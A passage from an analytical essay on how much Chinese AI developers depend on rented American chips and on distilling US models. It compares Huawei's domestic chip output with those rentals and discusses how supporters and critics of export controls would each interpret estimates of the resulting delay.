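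This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Institute for Progress relied partly on DeepSeek's R1 experiments, in which the student models were much further behind their teacher than Moonshot's models are behind Claude. The 6.5-month estimate is therefore more likely to overstate than understate the gain from distillation alone. ChinaTalk's author suspects the total gain from following American developers is somewhat larger, but that total includes published ideas and cheaper data, which Chinese companies would keep if they lost access to the models.

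DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thinks China is 6 to 18 months behind the US in AI, mainly because it lacks computing power (Li 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). Liang knows DeepSeek's constraints better than any outsider, but his range is wide enough to fit almost any estimate of how much distillation or rented chips contribute.

### Whether Chinese chips can replace rented ones

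The value of f depends largely on China's domestic chips. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations, using deliberately generous assumptions, found that even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, the total computing power of its output would fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, because Nvidia is growing faster.

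These percentages show that China cannot match American production, but f depends on how much compute Chinese developers would lose. The rentals that reporters have identified come to at most about 98,000 Blackwell chips, and Huawei's 2026 output is of the same order. But most of Huawei's output already has buyers, and a chip counts as a replacement only if the developer would not have received it anyway.

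If a fifth of Huawei's 2026 output went to developers that had lost rented chips, they would receive 12,400 to 32,000 B300 equivalents, or 13 to 33 percent of the identified rentals. In the first example, with 60 percent of compute rented and compute tripling every year, this would shorten the delay from 10 months to between 6 and 8. If developers could use Huawei's chips only half as efficiently as Nvidia's, the delay would be 8 to 9 months.

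Huawei may not be able to increase production quickly. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16 percent of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory, while the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. The chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT will move 4 terabytes of data per second to and from its memory, about a fifth as much as Nvidia's Rubin. A developer needs more Huawei chips for the same work, and each additional chip makes a long training run harder to keep stable.

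Some developers have begun to adapt. DeepSeek is rewriting its software for Huawei's chips, and VOA reports that Z.ai has also worked with Huawei on systems that use them. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether such systems can sustain long training runs. Chan would judge progress by how well Chinese models trained entirely on domestic chips perform. He expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks the switch to domestic chips could make China less vulnerable later. If it does, an f measured in early 2027 would be too low for 2029, and the same rule would cause a shorter delay.

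Developers can also replace rented chips with other American hardware. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI this year. These cards, normally used for games and design, fall just below the export limits. They lack the fast connections that a large training run needs, but a developer could use them to serve its models and keep its better chips for training.

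### How each side would read the number

| Estimate | Supporters of controls | Critics of controls |
|---|---|---|
| High, for example 12 months | Washington has leverage and should close the remaining gaps | China now has a strong reason to build its own chips |
| Low, for example 2 months | China still needs other American inputs, and the records miss hidden use | Controls cost American companies business and achieve little |

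Supporters of tighter controls already base their case on China being highly dependent on US inputs. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic argues that tighter controls on compute and distillation could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. A dependence estimate of 12 months would support the claim that these measures can slow Chinese developers, but it would not show that the lead would last once they adapted.

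A low estimate of dependence need not change the minds of people who support compute controls. The Council on Foreign Relations credits those controls with helping to produce a seven-month American lead, while warning that Chinese developers still exploit American technology. If losing rented chips would set Chinese developers back only two months, supporters could answer that limits on chip sales account for most of the lead. That is reasonable as long as they do not also cite rented chips as the main reason Chinese models are so good.

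Critics can take a high estimate of dependence as a warning against restrictions. A 2025 Hindustan Times opinion article, *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, argued that restrictions push Chinese companies to develop and export their own chips. The more a company depends on rented Nvidia chips, the more it gains from finding a domestic supplier. But China was already trying to build its own chips, so this argument needs evidence that the controls make domestic production grow faster.

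A low estimate of dependence would help critics of the restrictions. If cutting off an input would delay Chinese developers by just two months, the costs would be harder to justify. Anthropic might give up 5 to 7 percent of its revenue through its measures against distillation, according to Hindustan Times. Robert Lea already saw China's progress as a reason to doubt the chip restrictions. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that he also doubts whether American supremacy in AI can last, but it notes that only 3 of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

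A high estimate has also become an argument for slowing American AI development. ChinaTalk reasons that if Chinese developers gain about six months from following American models, they would have less to learn from if American companies held new models back, so the United States could regulate its own companies without losing its lead. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) calls for analysts to estimate directly what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. That estimate depends heavily on the split between rented chips and distillation, because holding back new models would deny Chinese developers better models to distill but would not reduce their access to rented chips.

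Qian found that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Until someone can, both sides can claim that any estimate supports them. They could make the November rule a fairer test by stating in advance what they expect. A supporter might predict that Kimi K4 will not appear before June 2027, or that it will trail the American frontier by at least ten months on CAISI's private tests. If Moonshot lost most of its overseas compute and still released the model in February, only six months behind, that supporter would have to accept a lower estimate of Moonshot's dependence on rented chips.
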